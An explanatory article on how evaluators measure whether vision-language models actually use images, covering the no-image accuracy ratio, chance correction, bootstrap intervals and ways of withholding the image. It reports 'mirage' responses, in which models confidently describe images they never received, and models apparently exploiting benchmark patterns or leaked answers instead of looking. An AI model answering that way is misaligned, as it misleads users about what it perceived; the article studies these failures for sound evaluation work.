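# Measuring whether vision-language models use the image: the generalisation ratio and its limits

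## Vision-language models and the question-only baseline

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to read charts, caption photographs and inspect medical scans. Evaluators test them largely through visual question answering, in which they give the model a picture and a question about it, then compare its answer with people's answers. If the picture shows a yellow banana and the question is "What color is the banana?", a model can answer "yellow" correctly even without the picture, because most bananas are yellow. That answer gets the same mark as one based on the picture.

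The banana example comes from Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015). Their paper, *VQA*, introduced the first large dataset for visual question answering. It uses the example to explain why a model given only the questions scored within about seven points of one that was also given the pictures. Evaluators have run versions of that comparison ever since. With-image accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly with the picture, and no-image accuracy is the share of the same questions it answers correctly without it. The generalisation ratio is no-image accuracy divided by with-image accuracy, so it equals 1 when the model is equally accurate with and without the picture.

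### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that it represents as long lists of numbers (vectors). It predicts the next token in a sequence, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. To influence this process, a picture must first be converted into vectors of the same kind. In the usual design, a vision encoder does most of the conversion and another component connects its output to the language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes this design at textbook length.

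Alibaba's Qwen3.8 is a typical case, and *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes its encoder stage by stage. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each into a vector. A stack of transformer layers then mixes information between patches, so the vector for a bit of yellow peel can also reflect the fruit bowl around it. Next, a small network merges every two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels. The visual tokens go into the same sequence as the question's tokens. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which describes the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the language model then treats them like any other token. Some other designs keep the visual vectors outside the sequence and give the language model extra attention layers to access them.

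Models differ in how finely they divide an image. For an image of 896 by 896 pixels, Google's Gemma 3 computes 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). *VTCBench* (2025) reports 784 tokens for Qwen3-VL at the same size. Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* gives one token for every 28-by-28-pixel block, or 1,296 tokens for an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

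Each visual token in Qwen3.8 represents about a thousand pixels, so detail can be lost before the image reaches the language model. More importantly here, the language model can run without visual tokens, so if an evaluator leaves out the image, it can still answer the question from the text alone. Even when visual tokens are present, the architecture does not force the answer to depend on them. Whether it does depends on what the model learnt in training.

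### How evaluators score the answers

The simplest questions have yes/no answers. Others are multiple-choice, commonly with four options, or free-form, where the model words its own answer. The chance level is the average accuracy of random guessing. It is 50% for yes/no questions if both guesses are equally likely, 25% for questions with four options, and close to zero for free-form questions with thousands of possible answers.

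Free-form answers are the hardest to mark, because "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be fair descriptions of the same wall. For the VQA dataset, Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers to every question. A model's answer earns full credit if it matches at least three of them exactly, two thirds if it matches two, and one third if it matches one. The marking script ignores capitalisation, punctuation and articles. Newer benchmarks often use a second language model to compare the answers, as *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) does.

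A model can score well above chance without seeing the image. On the yes/no questions in VQA, a program that always answers "yes" scored 70.81%, about 20 points above chance. A model can also use the answer options to guess correctly. *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (2016) tested a model on Visual7W, a dataset with four options per question, and found that it was competitive with systems that also used the image when it received only the questions and candidate answers. The VQA team had tried to guard against this in its multiple-choice version, which offers 18 options per question, including the ten most popular answers in the dataset and several plausible guesses from people who had not seen the image.

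### Language priors and shortcuts

All of these programs benefit from a language prior, which is whatever a model can infer about the answer from the wording, the options and its general knowledge. Part of this prior is knowledge about the world, like the usual colour of bananas, and part is an accident of how people built the dataset. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of VQA questions starting "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting "How many". The question writers could see the picture, so they mostly asked whether there was a clock tower when there was one, and "yes" was correct for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a", without looking at the image, scored 87%.

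A model takes a shortcut when it relies on such a regularity instead of the ability the test is supposed to measure. *To See or To Please* (2026) measures this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs with and without the image, and counts a case as a language shortcut when they are essentially the same. A strong prior does not show that a model took the shortcut, because a model can have learnt that most bananas are yellow and still report a green one correctly.

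### Needing the image, using it and seeing well

*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can answer correctly by seeing the evidence and reasoning from it, by guessing, or by seeing the evidence but answering from memory. All three count equally towards accuracy.

Whether a question needs the image depends on the question and on what the answerer already knows. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025), a model answered a question about the layers of the Earth even though the researchers had swapped the diagram for one of a brain, so that question plainly didn't need the image. Other cases are less clear-cut. Strictly speaking, the question about the banana's colour does need the image, since some bananas are green, but a guess will be right most of the time.

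A model used the image on a particular occasion if its answer would have changed had the picture shown something different. A model can ignore the image even when the question requires it. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B a picture of a pig that had been edited to change the number of legs. When they asked the model to draw a box around every leg, the boxes followed the edit. When they asked how many legs the pig had, the answer was the same as for the unedited animal. A model can also use the image to reach an answer that it could have guessed.

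A model may depend on the image and still misread it. The AllSpark Team give the example of a model that counted three white stripes on a shoe with four. Enlarging the whole photograph fourfold, which spread the stripes over eight visual tokens instead of two, produced the correct count. A larger image is unlikely to have changed a fixed expectation of three stripes, so lost detail is the more likely cause of the error. Expectation may still have played some part, because the photograph comes from VLMs-are-Biased, a collection of images of familiar objects edited to contradict expectations.

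There is also evidence from inside the models that they can encode what an image shows without using it in their answers. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained small classifiers to read the number of legs or similar parts from a model's intermediate layers. They tested these classifiers on edited pictures for which the model had given the familiar but wrong number. In about half of those cases for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one, the classifier at some intermediate layer put most of its probability on the correct count. This does not prove that the model could have used the count, but these errors do not appear to be failures of perception.

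Withholding the image most directly tests whether a given model needs it to answer a given set of questions correctly. Conclusions about whether the model uses the image when it has it, or how well it perceives images, require further argument.

### From VQA to VQA-CP

Crowd workers wrote the questions in the VQA dataset. They were asked to stump a "smart robot" with questions that any person could easily answer while looking at the scene, and were told that the image had to be necessary. This largely worked for human readers, whose accuracy was 40.81% with only the question and 83.30% with the image as well. A neural network of the time that received only the question scored 50.39% on the free-form task, and its counterpart with image features scored 57.75%. The image raised accuracy by about 42 points for people and 7 for the network, so the network's small gain cannot simply mean that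 the questions were answerable without looking. Image features did not help on "how many" questions, where the network's accuracy was 43.78% without them and 40.33% with them.

The network without pictures presumably beat people without pictures because it had learned the dataset's most common answers in training, and the people had no way of knowing them. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) found the same pattern on DAQUAR, another early dataset, where a question-only model scored 17.15% and people guessing without images scored 7.86%. The best model with images scored 19.43%.

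These question-only baselines were separate networks trained without images, so they measured how much a model can learn from a dataset's text alone. Researchers now usually make the comparison with a single trained vision-language model, withholding the image at test time. This measures how well a model trained on images performs without them.

*Yin and Yang* (2015) paired clipart scenes so that the same yes/no question had the answer "yes" for one scene and "no" for its partner. Goyal and colleagues extended the idea to photographs and to every type of question in the balanced dataset now known as VQA v2. For each question, crowd workers looked through 24 similar photographs and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer to both, so it must get at least one wrong. A language-only network trained on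 the original dataset scored 48.21% on that dataset and 41.40% on the balanced one.

The drop is smaller than one might expect. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures can still get half the marks for the pair, and for 22% of the questions the workers found no suitable second picture to pair with the first. In one of the paper's examples, workers struggled to find a photograph of a banana that wasn't yellow.

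Balancing the pairs still left question-only models an advantage, because the most common answers were the same in training and test. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) removed it by dividing the existing questions differently, and called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". In the version built from the first VQA dataset, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The accuracy of Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model at the time, fell from 55.86% on the original split to 26.88% on the new one.

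The paper's figures do not quite support the conclusion that the model had been ignoring the pictures. The question-only network's score also fell, from 48.23% to 20.16%, and the margin between the two models, a rough measure of what the picture added, shrank only from 7.6 points to 6.7. Most of the lost score had come from knowing the usual answers.

Madaan and colleagues call this history a "cat-and-mouse game" between benchmark designers and models, and today's models make it harder for the designers. The networks of 2015 learnt their priors from the training questions, so designers could remove the advantage by dividing the questions differently. A current vision-language model contains a language model that has learnt from a vast amount of text, and rearranging a benchmark does not remove that knowledge. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave five small commercial and open models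 the questions from AI2D, a benchmark about schematic diagrams, without the diagrams, and the models averaged 66.7%. Larger models can also answer many questions without the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models of late 2025 kept 70–80% of their with-image accuracy, on average over six benchmarks, when given no images.

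## How the ratio is calculated and corrected for guessing

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of a set of four-option questions with the images and 40% without them. Its generalisation ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, so it keeps two thirds of its accuracy when it loses the images. Its image gain, the difference between the two accuracies, is 20 percentage points. With V for with-image accuracy and B for no-image ("blind") accuracy, the formulas are:

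generalisation ratio = B / V

image gain = V − B

Researchers have not settled on a name for the ratio, and "generalisation ratio" is not an established term. Asadi and colleagues call it the mirage score. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls it naive retention. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts it from 1 and calls the result Visual Dependence, which would be 33% for the model above.

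Two models with the same ratio can have different gains. For example, a model that scores 90% with images and 60% without them has twice the gain of one that scores 45% and 30%. The gain can't exceed with-image accuracy. Singla and colleagues measured gains of 16 to 45 points for six open models, on questions that the models answered correctly only 1–9% of the time without the image. When no-image accuracy is that low, the gain nearly equals with-image accuracy, so it mostly ranks the models by how many questions they get right with the image.

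### The floor that guessing sets

Some of the 40% in the example will be lucky guesses. A model that got no help from the text and picked one of the four options at random would still score about 25%. If it scored 60% with the images, its ratio would be 25/60, or 0.42. Guessing therefore sets a minimum for the ratio, equal to the chance level divided by the accuracy with the images.

On a yes/no test, chance accuracy is 50% and with-image accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a model that guesses at random without the image has an expected ratio of at least 0.5, however well it uses the image. The expected ratio is 0.56 if the model scores 90% with the images and 0.83 if it scores 60%. Among models that guess at random without the images, those that use the images less well therefore have higher expected ratios.

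Ye and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on MMVP, a set of 300 two-option questions. The model scored 66% with the images and 50% without them, which gives a ratio of 0.76. Without the images, the model did no better than guessing, but the ratio alone might suggest that the images hardly mattered.

### Subtracting the chance level

The usual remedy is to subtract the chance level, c, from both accuracies before dividing:

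chance-corrected ratio = (B − c) / (V − c)

In the opening example this is (40 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 0.43, compared with 0.67 before the correction.

The formula follows from assuming that a model answers a share s of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)c, which rearranges to s = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c). In the example, s would be 46.7% with the images and 20% without them. Dividing 20 by 46.7 gives 0.43 again, because the 1 − c cancels. Subtracting c from both accuracies leaves the image gain at 20 points, although under this assumption the images raised s by 26.7 points.

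If the questions have different numbers of options, Ye and colleagues calculate the chance level by averaging 1 divided by the number of options over all questions. For example, a benchmark with equal numbers of two-option and four-option questions has a chance level of 37.5%. They set the chance level to zero for free-form answers, so the correction changes nothing. They report multiple-choice and free-form questions separately when a benchmark has both.

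Their audit of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model shows how much the correction can change the ratio. BLINK tests visual perception, and MathVerse poses mathematics problems with diagrams. The model's raw ratios on the two benchmarks are similar (0.83 and 0.85), as are its image gains (8.4 and 7.1 points). But chance level is much higher on BLINK, because many of its questions have few options. Without the images, the model scored only 3 points above chance on BLINK, compared with 13 points on MathVerse. The corrected ratios are therefore 0.27 for BLINK and 0.66 for MathVerse.

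The table gives these results along with those for MMVP and two other benchmarks. MMMU consists of college-level exam questions. MMStar has 1,500 questions, and Chen, Li and colleagues tried to exclude any that a language model could answer without the image (*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, 2024). All rows are for multiple-choice questions, and the brackets hold 95% intervals.

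| Benchmark | With image | No image | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 (0.57 to 0.74) |
| MMMU | 50.6% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 0.82 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.76 | 0.00 (−0.42 to 0.34) |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |

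MMVP and MMStar have very different raw ratios, but after the correction both are close to zero. This means that without the images, the model did not do measurably better than guessing.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that a model with no information about the answer picks each option equally often. If some answers are correct more often than others, a model can score above chance by always giving the most common one, as the program that always answered "yes" did on VQA. A model that scored 80% on those questions with the images, and matched the program's 71% without them by always answering "yes", would have a corrected ratio of 0.7, although it ignored the wording of every question when it had no images.

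An evaluator can instead subtract the score of a program that always gives the most common answer, a baseline that Chen and colleagues describe alongside random choice. This may subtract too much, since a model that has never seen the dataset doesn't know which answer is most common. It is better to balance the answers when building the benchmark. In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a six-option benchmark about cell biology, each option letter is correct for between 15.86% and 17.54% of the questions, so always choosing the most common letter would score less than one percentage point above chance (16.67%).

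Implausible options cause a similar problem. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese multiple-choice benchmark, reports that commercial models averaged 51.47% without the visual evidence, about 21 points less than with it. The chance level was 25.92%, so the corrected ratio is 0.55. The paper attributes the remaining correct answers to domain knowledge, lucky guesses and the elimination of unlikely options. If the models could rule out two of the four options on every question, guessing between the other two would score 50%, and using that as the chance level would lower the corrected ratio to 0.06. The true level of informed guessing is unknown but presumably lies between 25.92% and 50%.

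Correcting for elimination makes sense when estimating how many answers the model knew, but someone auditing the benchmark will want to count answers reached by elimination, because it is one way the text gives answers away.

The corrected ratio also becomes unreliable when with-image accuracy is close to chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. Ye and colleagues tested InternVL3-9B on multiple-choice questions from ViRL39K, a training collection with a chance level of 26.8%. The model scored 29.4% with the images and 20.5% without them, which gives a corrected ratio of −2.4, with an interval from −18.0 to 6.5. Gemma-3 scored 13.5% with the images and 8.6% without them, both below chance. Its corrected ratio is about 1.4, which would suggest that the images lowered accuracy, although the model was more accurate with them. This happens because the numerator and denominator are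 both negative. Neither problem is visible in the raw ratios, which are 0.70 for InternVL3-9B and 0.63 for Gemma-3. Ye and colleagues treat the corrected ratio as undefined unless with-image accuracy exceeds chance.

A model can score below chance if it declines to answer. When Chen and colleagues gave MMStar's questions to language models without the images, GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2%, about half the random-guessing score of 24.6%. The best score, 26.4%, came from the smallest model, which they suspect refused less often. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran OpenAI's gpt-5-nano on the same benchmark. Their program found no chosen option in 10.3% of the model's answers with the images and 67.5% without them. If such answers count as wrong, no-image accuracy depends as much on how readily the model guesses as on what it can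 infer from the text. A negative corrected ratio is often a sign that many answers were marked wrong for this reason.

Sometimes the chance level is open to dispute. HallusionBench asks yes/no questions, but models answer in their own words. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 59.8% with the images and 47.5% without them. Its corrected ratio is 0.79 if its answers count as free-form, with a chance level of zero, and −0.26 if the chance level is 50%. Ye and colleagues report both values. The 50% level seems more sensible, since the questions clearly call for a yes or a no.

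### Related measures

Chen and colleagues proposed two measures along with MMStar. Multimodal gain is the image gain under another name. Multimodal leakage also involves the language model from which developers built the vision-language model, tested before any training on images. With T for that language model's accuracy on the text alone:

multimodal gain = V − B

multimodal leakage = max(0, B − T)

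Leakage is meant to detect benchmark questions that got into the multimodal training data. If a vision-language model does much better without images than its underlying language model, it may have memorised some of the answers. On MMMU, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with the images and 43.6% without them, and its underlying language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7%. The multimodal gain is the 1.2-point difference between the first two scores, and the leakage is the 17.9-point difference between the last two.

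Memorisation is one possible explanation, but the training may also have made the model more willing to answer or better at following the answer format. Mixtral's score on MMMU rose from 25.7% to 35.1% when Chen and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt to reduce refusals and standardise the format. With 35.1% as the baseline, Sphinx-X-MoE's leakage would be 8.5 points instead of 17.9.

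The highest leakage in the MMStar results, 17.6 points for Monkey-Chat, is even harder to attribute to memorised answers. Monkey-Chat scored 38.3% with images, a gain of 13.5 points over its no-image accuracy of 24.8%, which is almost exactly what random guessing would produce. Its leakage was high only because the underlying language model, Qwen-7B, scored 7.2%. A more likely explanation is that Qwen-7B often failed to choose an option at all.

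The formula also sets negative differences to zero, which hides cases where the vision-language model scores lower without images than its language model. For example, Google's GeminiPro-Vision scored 39.4% on MMMU without images, while the text-only GeminiPro scored 42.9%.

The Perceptual Score is older and more general. Gat and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, designed it for models that combine several kinds of input, or modalities, such as images, text and sound. It measures how much accuracy falls when one modality no longer has any influence on the answer. Their method for images is to shuffle them, so that each question comes with a picture that belongs to another. With S for accuracy on the shuffled data and Z for a normalising constant, the score for images is:

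perceptual score = (V − S) / Z

If Z is with-image accuracy, this equals 1 − S/V, which is Fu and colleagues' Visual Dependence except that the model receives the wrong image instead of no image. The score is negative if the model does better with the wrong images than with the right ones. According to the paper's supplement, a low score can mean that the model doesn't use the images or that they contain too little information about the answer.

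Shuffling pairs questions with images that would not normally accompany them. Some of these images support the same answer as the original, while others support a different one. *SHAPE* (2022), which proposes a more detailed version of the score, argues that these cases push accuracy in opposite directions and partly cancel out in the total. A model's ratio can therefore differ depending on whether the images are shuffled or removed.

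### Averaging over benchmarks and models

Papers often summarise several benchmarks with one number. One way is to calculate a ratio for each benchmark and average the ratios, as Asadi and colleagues do with the mirage score. Another is to average the accuracies, then divide one average by the other. The two methods can give considerably different results.

Two ways of averaging the ratio across benchmarks give different results on the accuracies that Fu and colleagues publish for nine benchmarks, each averaged over eight open models. The mean of the nine ratios is 0.44, while mean no-image accuracy divided by mean with-image accuracy is 0.33. Much of the difference comes from RealWorldQA, on which the models scored 5.5% with the images and 6.1% without them, a ratio of 1.11. The mean of ratios gives RealWorldQA the same weight as CLEVR, on which the models scored 88.8% with the images and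 38.2% without them. The ratio of means weights each benchmark by its with-image accuracy, so CLEVR counts about sixteen times as much as RealWorldQA.

Averaging over models raises the same issue. On MMMU, Fu and colleagues' mean accuracies give a ratio of 0.92, while the mean of the eight models' ratios is 0.95. The least accurate model, InternVL3.5-1B, scored 27.3% with the images and has a ratio of 1.29, which raises the mean ratio.

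A mean of ratios makes sense if each benchmark should count equally, but a benchmark with very low accuracy can distort the result. Fu and colleagues warn about this for benchmarks on which the models score below 10% with the images, so they publish the raw accuracies. With both accuracies, readers can calculate either average.

Ratios can't be averaged over individual questions, because each answer is either right or wrong and the ratio is undefined whenever the model answers wrongly with the image. Studies that analyse individual questions need other statistics.

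### Putting an interval on the ratio

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different ratio. A paired bootstrap estimates how much the ratio would vary between samples. It requires a record of whether the model answered each question correctly with the image and whether it did so without it.

For a benchmark with 1,000 questions, the evaluator draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some questions come up several times and others not at all. The evaluator keeps the two results for each question together, calculates the ratio for this new set, and repeats the process many times. Ye and colleagues repeated it 10,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios. The procedure is the same for the corrected ratio, except that the evaluator also recalculates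 c for each new set if the number of options varies.

The pairing matters because a question that is easy without the image is usually easy with it too. If a draw happens to contain many easy questions, both accuracies rise and the ratio changes less than either of them. With J for the share of questions that the model answers correctly both ways, n for the number of questions and R for the raw ratio, an approximate formula for large samples is:

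variance of R ≈ [B(1 − B) + R²V(1 − V) − 2R(J − BV)] / (nV²)

The term with J reflects the effect of pairing. If the opening example has 1,000 questions, and the model answers correctly with the image every question it answers correctly without it, then J is 0.40 and the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.63 to 0.70. Resampling the two runs separately would ignore the overlap and give an interval of 0.61 to 0.73. The corrected ratio of 0.43 has a paired interval of about 0.36 to 0.50, nearly twice as wide as the raw ratio's, because subtracting chance makes the denominator smaller.

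The ratio can be almost useless when the sample is small. On the 62 free-form questions in MMMU, the Qwen model got six right with the images and three right without them, so the ratio is 0.5, but its interval runs from 0 to 1.

The bootstrap treats the questions as independent. If several questions share an image, the model may get them right or wrong together, and in that case an interval based on separate questions will be too narrow. The evaluator can instead resample whole images, keeping each image's questions together. Ye and colleagues similarly resample whole scenes from the artificial ones they built for their experiments.

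The interval also doesn't account for the choice of models. Degtiarev and colleagues tested three models on MMStar and counted the questions on which the group was exactly as accurate without the image as with it. The share was 20.2%, with a 95% interval from 18.2% to 22.3%. When they left out one model at a time, the share rose to 25.5%, 27.9% and 34.4%. It rose partly because exact ties are more likely with two models than with three, but the results also depended heavily on which model they left out.

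## Ways of taking the image away

A bootstrap interval shows how much the ratio might vary with the choice of questions, but not how much it depends on how the evaluator withheld the image. Ideally, the runs with and without the image would differ only in visual information, but every method of removal changes something else too.

The simplest method is to send the question alone. This removes the visual tokens, so the sequence is shorter and the question's tokens may sit at different positions. The prompt may also refer to a missing picture, which can lead the model to refuse to answer. In *Learning to Look*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the sequence length constant by skipping the vision encoder but leaving a placeholder at the position of each visual token. The language model then has to process placeholders that visual tokens would normally replace.

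The vision encoder turns a black or grey canvas into visual tokens as it does any other picture, but the canvas still gives the model evidence about the answer. The right answer to "Does the picture contain a dog?" is "no" for a grey canvas, whatever the original photograph showed. Random noise has the same problem, and it also looks unlike almost anything people photograph.

An unrelated photograph is a more ordinary input, but it may support an answer of its own, as the shuffled images behind the Perceptual Score may. It could even show what the question asks about, although careful pairing makes this rare. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) matched 3,000 questions with wrong images from the same domain, such as one chest X-ray for another. Their audit found two pairs in which the wrong image plausibly showed what the question asked about.

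### Grey canvas or no image: a driving test

The method used to take the image away can reverse the conclusion. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) showed models frames from a simulated highway and asked for one of five actions: stop, slow, straight, left or right. They then sent the same prompt with other inputs and counted how often the models chose the same action.

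For SmolVLM, a small open model, replacing the image with a grey rectangle left the action unchanged on 90.3% of frames, while sending no image left it unchanged on only 9.7%. Evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much the image mattered, depending on which method they used. The most likely explanation is that SmolVLM's action depended on whether the prompt contained an image and very little on what the image showed.

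The table gives the results for four larger models. Each figure is the share of 144 frames on which the action matched the one for the real frame.

| Model | Same frame again | Grey canvas | Noise | No image | Frame from another scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 33% |
| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 88% | 22% | 9% | 22% | 48% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
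| Kimi-K3 | 21% | 23% | 19% | 17% | 21% |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B output "stop" every time the road image was removed, regardless of the method. Cosmos3 output "slow" for a grey canvas and "stop" for noise.

MiniCPM-V-4.5 distinguished roads from non-roads and little else. All three ways of removing the image changed its action on every frame, which looks like complete dependence on the image. But it chose "slow" on 142 of the 144 real frames, and swapping in a frame from a different traffic scenario almost never changed its choice. If "slow" had been the correct action on most frames, MiniCPM would have had high with-image accuracy, while its no-image accuracy and generalisation ratio would both have been near zero.

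### Mirages and the Phantom-0 test

A model asked about a missing image can report that it is missing, guess openly, or answer as though it had the image. Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" for the last response, in which the model describes an image it never received and expresses no doubt. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model invents details while working from a real input or task. A mirage may still contain the correct answer.

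The Phantom-0 test has 200 open-ended questions about things such as chest X-rays, licence plates and paintings, ten in each of 20 categories, all given without an image. When asked what tissue a histology slide showed, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, both with textbook details. GPT-5 also judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither, and it averaged over 60% for the leading models of late 2025.

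This rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The models reported the missing image more often in their consumer apps than through the programming interfaces that researchers use, but this difference disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment. Phantom-0 therefore partly measures a model's tendency to accept what the prompt implies.

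The mirage rate also depends on what replaces the image. Ahmed and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 questions and found mirage rates of 73.9% with a black image, 37.5% with a wrong image from the same domain and 23.7% with a wrong image from another domain. The scoring explains part of the difference, because a response to a wrong image doesn't count as a mirage if it describes what that image shows, and a black image has nothing to describe.

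Mirage rates from different papers are not always comparable. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models, but a quarter of the inputs had the correct image and could not produce a mirage under the paper's definition, so the maximum possible rate was 75%. When the image was black or wrong, the models answered between 76% and 100% of the questions.

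The questions in Phantom-0 have no correct answers, so a mirage rate does not measure accuracy. It matters for the generalisation ratio because a model that always answers will score whatever is possible from the text alone, while one that points out the missing image will usually score zero.

### Saying nothing, or telling the model to guess

An evaluator who sends no image must decide whether to tell the model that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 both ways on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MicroVQA (1,042 questions about microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (2,000 medical questions) and MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU, with 1,730 questions in 30 academic subjects).

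The silent condition kept the usual prompt, which told the model to answer from the provided image and select exactly one option. The other condition added that the image had been removed and that the model should take its "best guess based on your knowledge" and write down its reason.

The model's accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt mentioned the missing image than when the image was left out without comment. On the two medical and biological benchmarks, accuracy without the mention was higher or about the same in every category of question. On MMMU-Pro, it was higher in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and equal in 2. If the two prompts were equivalent and the subjects independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand comparisons. The difference is probably real, at least for this model and these two prompts.

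Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes of answering. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the text. When it behaves as if an image were present, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it does not use when guessing. They conclude that asking models to guess, a common way of finding questions that don't need the image, may miss many of them. They acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference and needs testing by examining the models' internals.

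There are simpler explanations than a separate mode of answering. The added text states that the image is missing, invites a guess, directs the model to its knowledge and asks for a written reason, and any of these could lower accuracy. "Based on your knowledge", for instance, might discourage the model from ruling out implausible options or using patterns in how the questions were written. A model told to guess may also reason less before choosing.

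Caution may also explain the result, because some models decline medical questions when they detect that evidence is missing, and a declined question counts as wrong. The instruction to choose an option should limit refusals, but only counting them in each condition could rule this explanation out.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect no-image accuracy. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro scored higher without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. They suggest that the name helps the model recall the benchmark's patterns, or questions that leaked into its training data. If so, a few words can change how much a model recalls, and the accuracy gap between prompts that don't mention the missing image and prompts that ask the model to guess could be a similar effect. A better test of the two-mode account would change one element at a time,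 for example by telling the model that the image is missing while keeping every other instruction the same.

Whatever the mechanism, telling the model that the image is missing affects the ratio. With-image accuracy is the same either way, so GPT-5.1's ratio is higher on all three benchmarks when the evaluator doesn't mention the missing image. Someone checking whether questions can be answered from the text alone should run both versions, because a correct answer under either prompt is a warning sign. Omitting the image without comment also better imitates a failed upload.

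### Refusals and empty answers

No-image accuracy depends partly on how readily a model guesses, as the MMStar results showed. *Science Edge Evaluation*, by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows how widely models differ in their readiness to guess. Its 1,116 questions ask for conclusions from laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images. The researchers gave all of them to 28 models with the images removed. In 9.2% of the 31,248 text-only runs, the model said the image was missing and gave no answer. The share was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 51.2% for Grok 4.7.

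Two of the leading models show what this does to the ratio:

| Model | With image | No image | Said the image was missing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% | 0.37 |

The ratios may make GPT-6 Astra look more dependent on the images than Gemini 4 Argon only because it was less willing to guess. Without the images, GPT-6 Astra declined to answer almost half of the questions. It got 38% of the rest right, compared with 32% for Gemini 4 Argon, but this comparison is not fair either, since GPT-6 Astra presumably answered the questions where the text helped most. To match Gemini's no-image accuracy, it would have had to guess correctly on about 24% of the questions it declined, and nobody knows whether it could.

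Refusals can also raise the ratio if they occur when the image is present. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 500 of the 1,116 questions with images, which Han and colleagues attribute to refusals and safety filters. Its with-image accuracy was 30.6%, although it was correct on 56% of the questions it answered. Its no-image accuracy was 20.9%, so its ratio is 0.68, which is higher than Gemini's but is weak evidence of how much it uses images.

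An empty output differs from a refusal because the model may have been about to answer. Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions to five commercial and open models through APIs, with and without images, and capped most answers at 128 tokens. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 78.9% of the questions without the image and 38.4% with it. Three of the other models returned almost no empty outputs, and Llama-4-Scout returned them for 2.4% of the questions with images.

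The cap is a likely cause. De Curtò and colleagues found that a reasoning model returns an empty visible answer when it uses up its token allowance on reasoning. In their tests, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 64% of calls to one Kimi model and 60% of calls to another. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens and requesting structured output reduced these rates to 28% and 0.7%.

Counting empty outputs as wrong can make the image seem to improve a model's answers when the model only answers more often with it. GPT-5.5 produced an answer for 21.1% of the questions without the image and 61.6% with it. If empty outputs counted as wrong, its ratio would be 0.34 even if its answers were equally accurate with and without the image, and the image would appear to account for two thirds of its accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues avoid this by comparing accuracy only on questions that a model answered both ways,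 but that left 805 questions for GPT-5.5, and they warn that these are not a random sample.

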